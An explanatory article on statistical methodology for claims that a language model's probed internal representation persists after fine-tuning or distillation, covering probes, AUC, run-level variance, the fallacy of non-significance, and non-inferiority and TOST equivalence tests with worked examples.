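# Equivalence and Non-inferiority Tests for Claims That a Model's Internal Representation Persists

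## What it means for a representation to persist

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps, governed by weights that are set in training. Researchers often want to know whether the intermediate numbers carry some piece of information, such as whether a statement in the input is true. After training the network further, they may ask whether that information is still there. Papers that conclude it is tend to write that the representation "persists" or that the model "still encodes" the property. Equivalence and non-inferiority tests, statistical methods long used in drug trials, can support that conclusion, but only after "the representation persists" has been restated as a precise claim.

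### Reading a property from activations

Most of this research concerns language models. A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), and each of its several dozen layers computes an internal state for every token position (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). The state at one position can depend on earlier positions but not on later ones. Each state is a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the model's activations.

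A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For each prompt, Tsatsos averaged one layer's activations over the last eight tokens, which gave a vector x of between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. A logistic regression then learned one weight per number, and the probe's score for a prompt is w · x + b, the weighted sum plus an offset. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general scheme as a model f that produces the representation f_l(x) at layer l, where x is now the model's input, and a probe g that maps f_l(x) to a guess about the property. The score depends on g and the labelled examples as well as on f, even when a paper reports it as a fact about the model.

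Tsatsos had 450 training prompts and several thousand weights per probe. A classifier with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of so few examples, so only held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit the probe, can show that it detects the property. Tsatsos also sorted the prompts into eight groups whose safe and unsafe members share the same alarming words, and always tested the probe on a group not used to train it. Decodability means how well a probe detects the property on such held-out data.

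The usual measure here is AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, compute it by comparing every negative score Xᵢ with every positive score Yⱼ:

AUC = (number of pairs with Xᵢ < Yⱼ + ½ × number of ties) / (number of pairs)

Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

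Whether an AUC of 0.9 is good depends on the baseline, which is the score achievable without the representation. On XSTest, a prompt set whose safe requests contain alarming words, Tsatsos's probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, while the best classifier that saw only the text reached 0.728. The advantage is decodability minus the baseline. It was large on XSTest but only 0.03 to 0.20 on an independent set of prompts, so part of what the probes detected there was available from the wording alone. Another baseline comes from the control tasks Belinkov describes, in which the researcher gives the probe random labels to measure how well it can score by memorising.

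### Runs and the statistics of comparing them

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during training, so the same training procedure gives a somewhat different model with a new seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed set the starting values of some newly added weights and the order of the training data, while everything else stayed the same. The variance between the resulting models was roughly twice the variance due to the finite set of test questions, which is what the usual error bar describes.

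For this reason the unit of evidence is the run: one independent repetition of every random stage of training that the claim covers. Refitting a probe ten times on one trained model does not produce ten runs, and neither does testing it on ten thousand prompts. Knopov and Shvai make the point with a short formula. Write σ² for the variance in true AUC between runs and v for the noise that comes from having finitely many test items. If each of n runs has its own test sample, the variance of their mean AUC is

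(σ² + v) / n

A larger test set shrinks v and leaves σ² where it was. Only more runs help with σ².

The square root of that variance is the standard error of the mean, the typical distance between the average of n runs and the average one would get from unlimited runs. The difference between two groups' averages also has a standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the variances of the two averages. An example from Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, helps explain four more terms that depend on the standard error. In two trials, the observed difference between groups is 3, but the standard error is 2 in trial A and 1 in trial B.

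The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, usually that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation are true. It is 0.13 in trial A and 0.003 in trial B. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant when p is at or below a cut-off fixed beforehand, usually 0.05. A 95% confidence interval contains all the values of the true difference that researchers would not reject at a cut-off of 0.05. Here it is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is about −0.9 to 6.9 in trial A and 1.0 to 5.0 in trial B. Over many valid uses, 95% of such intervals contain the true value.

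Power is the probability, before the study, that the test will reject the null hypothesis if a specified alternative is true. If the true difference is 3, trial B had about an 85% chance of a significant result, and trial A had about a 32% chance.

None of these numbers is the probability that a hypothesis is true, though people very often read them that way. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misreadings in every group, including statistics teachers. A null hypothesis can also specify an effect other than zero. As Greenland and colleagues note, one can equally well test whether an effect is larger than some chosen amount. Equivalence and non-inferiority tests both rely on this.

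### Four claims behind one word

Someone who writes that a representation persisted through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) may mean any of four things.

| What persists | The claim | What a researcher measures |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability by a refitted probe | A probe trained anew on the changed model still reads the property. | Held-out AUC of a separate probe for each model |
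| Function of a frozen probe | The probe trained on the original model, applied unchanged, still reads the property. | Held-out AUC of one probe on both models' activations |
| Geometry | The changed model arranges its activations as the original did. | A similarity index, or the angle between corresponding directions |
| Use | The model's outputs still depend on the information. | The change in output when the researcher removes or alters the information |

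The refitted probe supports the weakest of these claims. A high score shows that the information is available, but *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that the score does not show how much that information shapes the representation.

Whether a frozen probe still works matters to anyone who has already installed one, such as companies and auditors that use probes to watch for harmful requests. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning frequently made such probes unreliable. Every part of a frozen probe must stay unchanged. Tsatsos, for instance, carried over the original model's scaling constants along with the probe's weights. If a frozen linear probe works, refitting could have found the same probe, so with enough training data a refitted linear probe should do about as well or better. But a refitted probe's success does not imply that the frozen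 one will do as well. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on code, while a refitted probe's fell only to 0.792.

A claim about geometry is incomplete unless it specifies which changes are ignored. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that comparing two models by linear regression ignores any invertible linear transformation, including stretching and shearing, while Procrustes analysis, which finds the best rotation from one set of activations to the other, ignores only rotations and reflections. Linear CKA, a popular index that compares the similarities between inputs, also ignores uniform scaling, as *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves. If fine-tuning only rotated the whole activation space, linear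 CKA would show a perfect match and a refitted linear probe could do as well as before, but a frozen probe's accuracy might drop to chance.

Use is the strongest of the four claims, and no probe score establishes it. As Belinkov points out, the researcher trains the probe after the model is finished, so the probe may pick up information that the model's own later layers don't. Researchers can test for use by intervening on the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues found the direction that a probe reads, removed it from the activations and measured the change in the model's performance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies the same idea to individual features of a true/false probe. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared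 with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. To show that use persists, a researcher would need to run this kind of experiment on the model both before and after the change.

An equivalence test can take any of the four as its outcome, provided that each run yields one number.

### Across training, and across steps

So far, persistence has meant that a representation survives a change to the model. It can also mean that information lasts while an unchanged model processes a text. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) studies this second sense in Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a running state. The model was given a list of names and professions, and probes were trained to recover the profession in a target entry from the running state saved at later entries.

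Distance can also be measured forwards, as the number of events between the activation a researcher reads and the later event a probe has to predict. This number is the horizon. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories and took activations at the end of each plot event. They used a separate probe for each horizon to predict the type of the later event. The probes did better than a constant guess at least four events ahead, but they beat both of the main text-only predictors only for the next event.

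Some researchers say a model is planning when its later output can be decoded from its current activations. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition but cautions that a complex enough probe may infer a plan that the activations do not contain, and that a failed probe does not rule out a plan.

Plotting decodability against horizon gives a curve, and with a curve for each version of the model the two senses of persistence become separate features of one graph. How slowly a single curve falls as the horizon grows shows how well the information lasts over steps. The gap between the curves at a given horizon h shows what the change to the model cost:

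loss(h) = AUC before the change at h − AUC after the change at h

If a curve falls steeply but is identical before and after fine-tuning, the information fades quickly over steps but persists through training. Fine-tuning may instead preserve the information at horizon 1 and remove it at horizon 8, and an average over horizons could easily hide that loss.

The two curves have to come from models that differ only in the change under study. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed for upcoming tokens and final answers in an off-the-shelf model and one they had trained on their tasks. Because the two started from different base models of different sizes, comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that it does.

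Even comparing a model before and after training on a new task can mislead. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traced the slow loss of representations in small transformers to noise that accumulates in the weight updates. If that holds more widely, any long stretch of further training may erode a representation, whatever the new data contain. A comparison with the original model would then wrongly attribute that damage to the new task. It is safer to compare with a control arm, a group of runs that get the same amount of further training on neutral material. "AUC before" in the formula then becomes the control arm's AUC.

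### Writing a claim that a test can reject

A testable claim fills in every blank in a sentence like this one:

> Across [population of runs], [the change] lowers the mean AUC of a [frozen or refitted] [type of probe] for [property] at [layer] by less than [tolerated loss] on [set of prompts] at [horizons].

Each blank needs to be filled in because leaving it open could let the claim turn out right by accident. The property needs a labelling rule because the probe learns only the labels. Tsatsos's labels, for example, record what a well-calibrated model should refuse, which is not quite the same as what is harmful. If the layer isn't specified, a researcher can search afterwards for one where nothing was lost. In one of Tsatsos's models, the best layer ranged from 27 to 45 depending on which prompts were used for training, so a researcher could have many layers to choose from. The type of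 probe matters because a flexible probe may still detect a property that a linear one no longer can.

The result applies only to the population that the runs were sampled from. Fine-tuning one pretrained model with many seeds gives a result about fine-tuning that model. The result doesn't cover other pretrained models, even from the same recipe, unless the experimenter repeats pretraining too. The claim is also about the mean over those runs, so an occasional run can have a large loss even when the mean loss is small.

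Knopov and Shvai distinguish between a claim about one fixed test set and a claim about the wider population from which its prompts came. If the change to the model happens to hurt more on the test prompts than on others, no number of runs will reveal this, because every run uses the same prompts. A claim about the population therefore has to count the prompts as a further source of uncertainty.

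A persistence claim should state its horizons because the loss at one distance is little evidence of the loss at another, and the choice of horizons needs its own justification. The last part of the claim is the tolerated loss, or margin, δ, which is the smallest loss that would count against persistence. Most published claims don't state a margin. Tsatsos omits it too, but is unusually careful to describe the result as "similar observed accuracy, not demonstrated equivalence".

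To apply the template, suppose a research group has models whose activations carry information about a future event, and wants to know whether that information survives training on a new task. Runs in the control arm continue training on neutral text, while runs in the treated arm train for equally long on the new task. In every run, the group refits a separate linear probe for each of the horizons 1, 2, 4 and 8, using activations from one layer chosen in advance, and measures each probe's AUC for predicting the event on a fixed set of prompts. The group's claim is then that, across independent runs of this recipe, training on the new task instead of neutral text lowers the mean AUC by less than δ at each of the four horizons.

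## Why a non-significant difference does not show persistence

Researchers usually support a claim like the one above with a difference test, but a non-significant result doesn't show that the representation persisted. Suppose the group compared the mean AUC of its two arms, found a p-value of 0.4, and reported that the representation survived training on the new task. It might easily get the same p-value if the training had done real damage and the experiment was too small to detect it.

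### What a difference test can show

The null hypothesis of a difference test is that the true loss is zero, and a p-value above 0.05 means only that the data would not be surprising if that were so. The same data might be no more surprising if the loss were 0.03, which the researcher hasn't checked. As Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests*, the study may have lacked the power to detect a real effect.

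If a non-significant difference counts as evidence of persistence, persistence is easiest to "confirm" with a poor experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on the new task really lowers the mean AUC by 0.03. If the standard error of the difference is 0.01, an observed loss becomes significant at about 0.02, and the chance of a non-significant result is 15%. If the standard error is 0.03, the observed loss has to reach about 0.06, and the chance of a non-significant result rises to 83%. Cutting the number of runs to a ninth would triple the standard error in this way.

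Medical statisticians have complained about this mistake for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. With that sample, they would have had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile had existed, the same chance as if there were no difference at all. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

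Several non-significant results together are not necessarily evidence of no effect either. Altman and Bland also mention 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant benefit, yet the trials combined showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment because most of the individual trials had looked negative. A series of small probing studies, each reporting no significant loss, could miss a consistent loss in the same way.

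Researchers often treat a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on non-significance. Equivalence claims about language models often have a related problem. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, for example one that stores its weights less precisely, was equivalent to the original. None stated in advance how large a difference would count against equivalence, and five reported too little for a reader to assess the claim numerically. Singh does not call any of the claims false, since a model may well be equivalent even if nobody has shown it.

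### Which losses the interval still allows

A confidence interval is more useful than a significance test because it shows which losses are compatible with the data, and zero is only one of them. If a 95% interval for the loss runs from −0.01 to 0.06, the data are compatible with no loss but also with a loss of 0.06, which matters more for a claim of persistence. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, apply this reading to a study that had called adenoid removal ineffective against ear infections, although its interval included an 18-percentage-point absolute reduction in risk.

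A small machine-learning experiment shows how little a non-significant difference can mean. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, compared two ways of training image classifiers that also learn how typical an image is. Knopov trained two models with each method and measured how well each distinguished images like its training data from five other image sets. The models' average AUCs were 0.6998 and 0.7047 with the standard method, and 0.7003 and 0.7155 with the alternative.

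The two means differ by only 0.0056, and an ordinary difference test on these four numbers gives a p-value of about 0.6. This does not show that the methods perform equally well, though many authors would have written that it does. Knopov ran an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is a difference of 0.01 or more in either direction, and could not reject it (p = 0.33). In their later analysis of the same data, Knopov and Shvai give a 90% confidence interval of −0.032 to +0.043 for the alternative minus the standard method. If the standard method had been a control arm and the alternative a treated arm, the data would have been compatible with either a loss of three times the margin or a gain of four times the margin.

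Knopov and Shvai simulated their experiment, which had two runs per method, using the variance they had observed. They found that it would certify equivalence only about 3% of the time even if the methods were identical. They estimate that about 12 runs per method would have given a good chance of certifying it. Both figures are rough because they depend on a variance estimated from four runs.

By the same reasoning, failing to establish equivalence is not evidence of a difference. Knopov and Shvai also compared two optimisers, using ten pairs of small image classifiers matched by seed. With all ten pairs, they could conclude that mean accuracy differed by less than 0.01. With only two pairs, they could conclude this for about 4% of the 45 possible selections.

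An interval is informative about losses only if it reflects the variation between runs. When Knopov kept the four trained models fixed and resampled only the test images, the 95% interval narrowed to between +0.0040 and +0.0073, which excludes zero. Knopov calls this misleading because the interval describes those four models and gives little information about the methods that produced them. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations, when runs varied a lot, intervals of this kind contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, however many runs there were. Someone who resamples prompts for a single fine-tuned model faces the same problem and could wrongly rule out a serious loss.

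### Power computed from the observed effect

Researchers sometimes defend a non-significant result by showing that the test had enough power. One way is to calculate observed power, which is the probability of a significant result if the true difference equals the observed one. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended calculating power after the experiment, and noted that popular statistics software supplied observed power along with the results.

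Their objection is that observed power contains no information beyond the p-value. Take a one-sided test with a known standard error, and let z be the observed loss divided by that standard error. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

p = 1 − Φ(z)

observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z)

where 1.645 is the value z must exceed for significance at 0.05. Both quantities depend only on z, so either one determines the other. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, a p-value of 0.20 gives 21%, and a p-value of 0.50 gives 5%. In this test, nobody can ever report a non-significant result with high observed power. Other tests can produce exceptions, but the calculation still adds nothing to the p-value.

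Observed power also ranks experiments in the wrong order. Of two non-significant results, the one with the higher observed power has the smaller p-value, and so provides more evidence of a loss. A researcher who treats high power as support for persistence would count that same result as the stronger evidence that nothing was lost. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) partly defends post-hoc power. It argues that researchers trust planned power too readily and distrust post-hoc power too much, when both may depend on an uncertain estimate of the effect. That is a fair warning about planning, but it doesn't make observed power evidence of persistence. Some calculations made after an experiment are still useful, such as Knopov and Shvai's 3% figure. It assumes a true difference of zero, and they use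 it to explain why the design was likely to fail, not as evidence about the two methods.

### With enough runs, a trivial loss is significant

Difference tests can also lead researchers to wrongly deny persistence. Additional runs shrink the standard error, so any nonzero true loss, however small, will eventually become significant. Further training changes a model's weights, so there is little reason to expect its effect on a probe's AUC to be exactly zero.

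Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for fine-tuning 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained with a different seed. The task was to judge how one sentence relates to another. The mean accuracies differed by 0.0040, with a 90% interval of 0.0028 to 0.0052. This interval excludes zero but lies entirely below their margin of 0.01. Someone who looked only at the difference test would correctly report that the learning rate affected accuracy, but might wrongly infer that the effect was large enough to matter.

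With a large number of test items, a difference too small to matter can still be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used an equivalence test for this reason. It had more than 11,000 paired trials, and it notes that at this size, an AUC negligibly different from 0.5 would still differ significantly from chance.

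Whether a difference test seems to support persistence therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. The same small loss may be read as "no change" with three runs and as "degradation" with three hundred. Significance and equivalence are separate questions, and Lakens notes that a result can be both significantly different from zero and statistically equivalent, or neither. The BERT comparison is an example of the first case, and Knopov's result is an example of the second.

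### Non-significance from a well-powered study

A defender of the usual practice might reply that a non-significant result is good enough when the study was designed to have high power. Hoenig and Heisey attribute a version of this view to Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook on power analysis. If a study has a probability of 1 − β of detecting a loss of δ and the result is not significant, Cohen would conclude that the loss is smaller than δ, with a risk of β.

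This reasoning is partly right. If the power calculation was correct and the true loss were δ or more, a non-significant result would occur with probability at most β, so the researcher has a known upper bound on the error rate. The researcher also has to say how large a loss would matter.

The conventional target of 80% power is too low because it leaves a 20% risk of missing a loss of exactly δ. In an invented example, a standard error of 0.01 gives 80% power to detect a loss of 0.028. An observed loss of 0.018 is not significant (p = 0.07), but the upper limit of the 90% interval is 0.034, so the data do not exclude a loss of 0.028.

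At 95% power this problem disappears because, if the standard error is known, any non-significant result also rejects a loss of δ in a one-sided test at 0.05. Hoenig and Heisey argue that even power above 95% isn't enough. In their example, an observed effect of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255 is not significant, and the power to detect an effect of 4 is 97%, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.01 to 4.01) includes 4. The example is weaker than it looks, because a one-sided test at 0.05 would reject an effect of 4 (p = 0.026).

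A more serious problem is that the actual power may differ from the planned power. If the standard deviation across runs is twice what was expected, a design meant to have 95% power has only about 44%. Cohen's β does not change with the variation observed in the data.

The natural fix is to recalculate the power to detect δ using the observed variation. Drug researchers once did this routinely to show that two formulations of a drug were equivalent. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes their rule, the power approach, which declares equivalence if the difference is not significant at 0.05 and the estimated power to detect δ is at least 80%. Unlike observed power, this calculation uses a difference chosen for its importance, and the 80% requirement screens out very imprecise studies.

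Schuirmann found that the rule gives strange results among the studies that remain. In one example, δ is 20 units, the observed difference is 10, and the estimate of variation has 10 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much data it is based on. The table compares the power approach with an equivalence test for two possible standard errors.

| Standard error | Difference test | Power approach | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
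|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not significant | Equivalent | −0.9 to 20.9 | Equivalence not shown |
| 2 | Significant | Equivalence not shown | 6.4 to 13.6 | Equivalent |

Under the power approach, the imprecise study passes even though its interval extends past 20, and the precise study fails even though its interval is well within the margin. As the standard error approaches zero, the observed difference must be ever closer to zero to pass. A more precise experiment therefore makes equivalence harder to establish when there is a small but harmless difference.

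Schuirmann also calculated how often the power approach gives the wrong answer. When the true difference equals δ, it can declare equivalence up to 6% of the time with 10 degrees of freedom and 9.6% with 40, and this maximum approaches 20% as the degrees of freedom increase. In very precise studies, the power approach often fails to declare equivalence even when the true difference is smaller than δ. When the standard error was one-eighth of δ, it had almost no chance of declaring equivalence for a true difference of about 0.6δ, while an equivalence test would do so more than 90% of the time.

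A researcher with a well-powered study does not need the power approach. They can use the same means and standard error to test directly whether the loss is smaller than δ. In that test, greater precision makes a true claim of persistence easier to support.

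## The two tests and how to choose between them

To test whether a loss is smaller than the margin δ, a researcher swaps the usual hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that the loss is at least δ, and the researcher may claim persistence only after rejecting it.

### Non-inferiority

Write L for the true mean loss, D for the observed one (the control arm's mean AUC minus the treated arm's) and SE for the standard error of D. The non-inferiority test sets the null hypothesis L ≥ δ against the alternative L < δ. Its statistic is the distance from the margin to the observed loss, in standard errors:

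t_upper = (D − δ) / SE

The researcher rejects the null at the 0.05 level if t_upper is below −t*, where t* is the 95th percentile of the t distribution. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution, which account for the uncertainty in an SE estimated from few runs. t* is 2.13 with 4 degrees of freedom and 1.86 with 8, and it approaches the normal value of 1.645 as the degrees of freedom increase. The null includes every loss of δ or more, but testing δ alone is enough because a larger true loss would make a small observed loss even less likely.

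The name of the test is easy to misread because a non-inferior treated arm can still be worse than the control arm by any amount less than δ.

### Equivalence

The usual equivalence test is called TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". It keeps the test above and adds one in the other direction, whose null hypothesis is that AUC rose by δ or more, so that L ≤ −δ. The extra statistic is

t_lower = (D + δ) / SE

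and the researcher rejects this null if t_lower is above t*. Equivalence requires both rejections, so the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two.

TOST runs two tests but doesn't need the usual correction for multiple testing. The true loss cannot be both above δ and below −δ, so at most one of the two nulls is true. Wrongly claiming equivalence requires rejecting the true null, which happens at most 5% of the time.

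Lakens works through a replication of a psychology study, which had reported that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgments. In the replication, the average judgment on a seven-point scale was 5.25 among 95 control participants and 5.22 among 89 participants exposed to organic food. The margin was 0.384 points and the standard error about 0.13, so t_upper was about −2.7 and t_lower about 3.1. The p-values were 0.004 and 0.001, so Lakens could reject differences of 0.384 points or more in either direction.

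### Why a 90% interval gives the same answer

TOST at the 0.05 level succeeds exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the loss lies between −δ and δ. The proof, which Knopov and Shvai include in their protocol, only rearranges the two rejection rules:

t_upper < −t* exactly when D + t* × SE < δ

t_lower > t* exactly when D − t* × SE > −δ

The 90% interval runs from D − t* × SE to D + t* × SE, because t* leaves 5% in each tail. Both tests therefore reject exactly when the whole interval is inside the margins. In the organic food replication, the interval is about −0.19 to 0.25, well within the margins of ±0.384.

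Non-inferiority requires only the first of these two lines, so the test succeeds when the upper end of the interval is below δ, however far the lower end extends.

Many researchers report 95% intervals by habit. Comparing a 95% interval with the margin amounts to running each test at the 0.025 level. This is legitimate but stricter, so some results that would pass at the 0.05 level will fail.

The proof assumes that the interval and the tests use the same SE and t*. A bootstrap interval, made by resampling the data many times, may behave differently. Knopov and Shvai note that resampling n runs understates the variance of their mean by a factor of (n − 1)/n, which is a severe error when n is two or three. In one of their simulations, with two runs per method and high variation between runs, a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true difference only about 84% of the time, even though it resampled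 both runs and test items. They use the t-based test to decide equivalence and the bootstrap to describe uncertainty.

### Paired runs and independent runs

The right SE depends on how the experimenter produced the runs. If every treated run has its own matching control run, for instance because both continue from the same starting model with the same seed, the test should use the n differences within pairs. With s_d for their standard deviation,

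SE = s_d / √n, with n − 1 degrees of freedom

If the arms are independent, the Welch form is safer than the older method of pooling the two variances, because it doesn't assume that the arms vary equally. Training on a new task could easily produce more variable runs than training on neutral text. With standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and run counts n₁ and n₂,

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

degrees of freedom = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

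The choice can decide the result. In this small invented study, five starting models each go through both arms.

| Starting model | Control AUC | Treated AUC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.842 | 0.838 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.803 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.828 | 0.827 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.854 | 0.840 | 0.014 |

The mean loss is 0.008 either way. The paired form gives an SE of 0.0024 and a 90% interval of 0.003 to 0.013, so a margin of 0.02 is comfortably met. The Welch form gives an SE of 0.0118 and an interval of −0.014 to 0.030, and the same margin is not met. The starting models differ far more from one another than the two arms do, and only the paired form removes those differences. Its variance is

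s_d² = s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

where r is the correlation between the paired AUCs, here 0.96.

Pairing widens the interval when r is close to zero, because the paired test has fewer degrees of freedom. In this example it has 4 and the Welch test has 8, so with uncorrelated pairs the paired interval would be about 15% wider. The pairs also have to come from the design, not from listing two arms of unrelated runs side by side.

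The Welch test is approximate, so its error rate can differ from 5%. Knopov and Shvai checked this in simulations with 2 to 20 runs per method and a true difference exactly equal to the margin. The highest rate of false equivalence across 108 settings was 6.3%, about as high as chance would make the largest of 108 results. When they made the variation between runs skewed or heavy-tailed, the rate never exceeded 5.3%.

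### When a claim has one side and when it has two

"Nothing was lost" is a one-sided claim, so it needs only the non-inferiority test. An example is the hypothetical research group's claim that training on a new task lowers mean AUC by less than δ. If AUC went up, the information would still be there.

A claim that a property is unchanged is two-sided. Suppose an experimenter tries to erase one property from a model and measures a second property to check that the erasure was selective. A rise in the second property's AUC would count against selectivity as much as a fall, since either would show that the intervention had affected that property. Knopov and Shvai chose a two-sided test for a similar reason when they reanalysed Knopov's two training methods. They wanted to know whether the methods were interchangeable. A large deficit would have ruled out the newer method as a replacement, and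 a large advantage would have justified its extra complexity.

Lakens notes that the two margins can differ, so a study could tolerate a gain of 0.05 but a loss of only 0.02.

Any result that passes TOST also passes the non-inferiority test with the same δ, so a researcher can draw both conclusions from one confidence interval without correcting for multiple testing. But a researcher who planned to show equivalence and showed only non-inferiority should also report that the equivalence test failed.

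### Significantly different, within the margin, both or neither

Running a difference test and TOST on the same data gives one of four combinations of results. This table uses invented intervals for the loss in AUC and a margin of 0.02.

| Significantly different from zero? | Within the margin? | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | −0.008 to 0.012 | −0.006 to 0.010 | Any change is smaller than the margin, and its direction is unclear |
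| Yes | Yes | 0.002 to 0.018 | 0.003 to 0.017 | There is a loss, and it is smaller than the margin |
| Yes | No | 0.009 to 0.041 | 0.012 to 0.038 | There is a loss, which may be smaller or larger than the margin |
| No | No | −0.019 to 0.039 | −0.015 to 0.035 | Inconclusive |

In the third row, the significant loss and failed equivalence test do not prove that the loss is too large, because the interval contains both 0.012, which would be tolerable, and 0.035, which would not. People often misread this combination as proof, an inference that Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) warn against in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*.

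To show that a loss exceeds the margin, a researcher needs another test, with the null hypothesis L ≤ δ. Isager and Fitzgerald combine this test with TOST and a matching test for large gains. They call a loss too large only if the whole 95% interval lies above δ, and call the change negligible if the 90% interval lies between the margins. The 95% interval is wider because, when the true change is small, a false alarm can occur in either direction. Adding these tests doesn't reduce the power of the equivalence test. In persistence research, the combined procedure can distinguish evidence that the representation was damaged from a failure to show that it survived, which a failed TOST alone cannot do.

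### A worked case: do probes survive distillation?

Tsatsos asked whether a frozen probe for harmful requests still works on models derived from the original. The study used four base models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.1, with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each had two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

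The test had eight folds, each with a different prompt group held out. Tsatsos used the other seven groups to choose a layer and train a probe on the base model, then measured the probe's AUC on the held-out group in both the base model and the successor. Subtracting one AUC from the other in each fold gave eight paired differences for each successor. Tsatsos reported their mean with a 95% interval based on 7 degrees of freedom.

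Multiplying each half-width by 1.895 / 2.365, or 0.80, converts these 95% intervals to 90% intervals, because with 7 degrees of freedom a 95% interval extends 2.365 standard errors each way and a 90% interval extends 1.895. The table shows the distilled models. Tsatsos subtracted the base model's AUC from the successor's, so a negative number is a loss. Non-inferiority requires the lower end of the interval to be above −δ.

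| Base model | Change in AUC, with 95% half-width | 90% interval | Non-inferiority at 0.02 | Equivalence at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −0.003 ± 0.042 | −0.037 to +0.031 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.011 ± 0.023 | −0.029 to +0.007 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.003 ± 0.017 | −0.011 to +0.017 | Shown | Shown |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.010 ± 0.016 | −0.003 to +0.023 | Shown | Not shown |

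A difference test would find no significant change in any of the four, since every 95% interval includes zero. At a margin of 0.02, their results on the equivalence and non-inferiority tests differ. The Math-7B probe lost only 0.003 on average, but it fails both tests because its results varied so much between prompt groups that a loss of 0.03 remains plausible. The 32B probe passes non-inferiority easily but fails equivalence because it may have improved by slightly more than 0.02. At a margin of 0.05, all four pass both tests.

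These two margins are illustrations chosen after the results were known, so none of the passes confirms a claim made in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, treats margins derived from the data more modestly, as "exclusion bounds", which give the effect sizes that the data rule out. Read this way, the four intervals rule out losses greater than 0.037, 0.029, 0.011 and 0.003.

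Even those bounds are too optimistic, because any two folds share six of their seven training groups, so the eight differences are not independent and the intervals are too narrow. Tsatsos says that one dataset cannot show by how much. We can still calculate how much widening each result could withstand. The 14B model would still pass non-inferiority at 0.02 if its interval were 1.6 times as wide, and the 32B model would if its interval were 2.3 times as wide. The Math-7B result would fail at 0.05 if its interval were about 1.4 times as wide.

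Other reasonable choices of analysis also change the results. When Tsatsos repeated the comparison with one fixed layer per family, the Llama probe's change was −0.019 ± 0.049, mostly because of large losses on two prompt groups. The 90% interval reaches about −0.058, so the probe fails the test even with a margin of 0.05.

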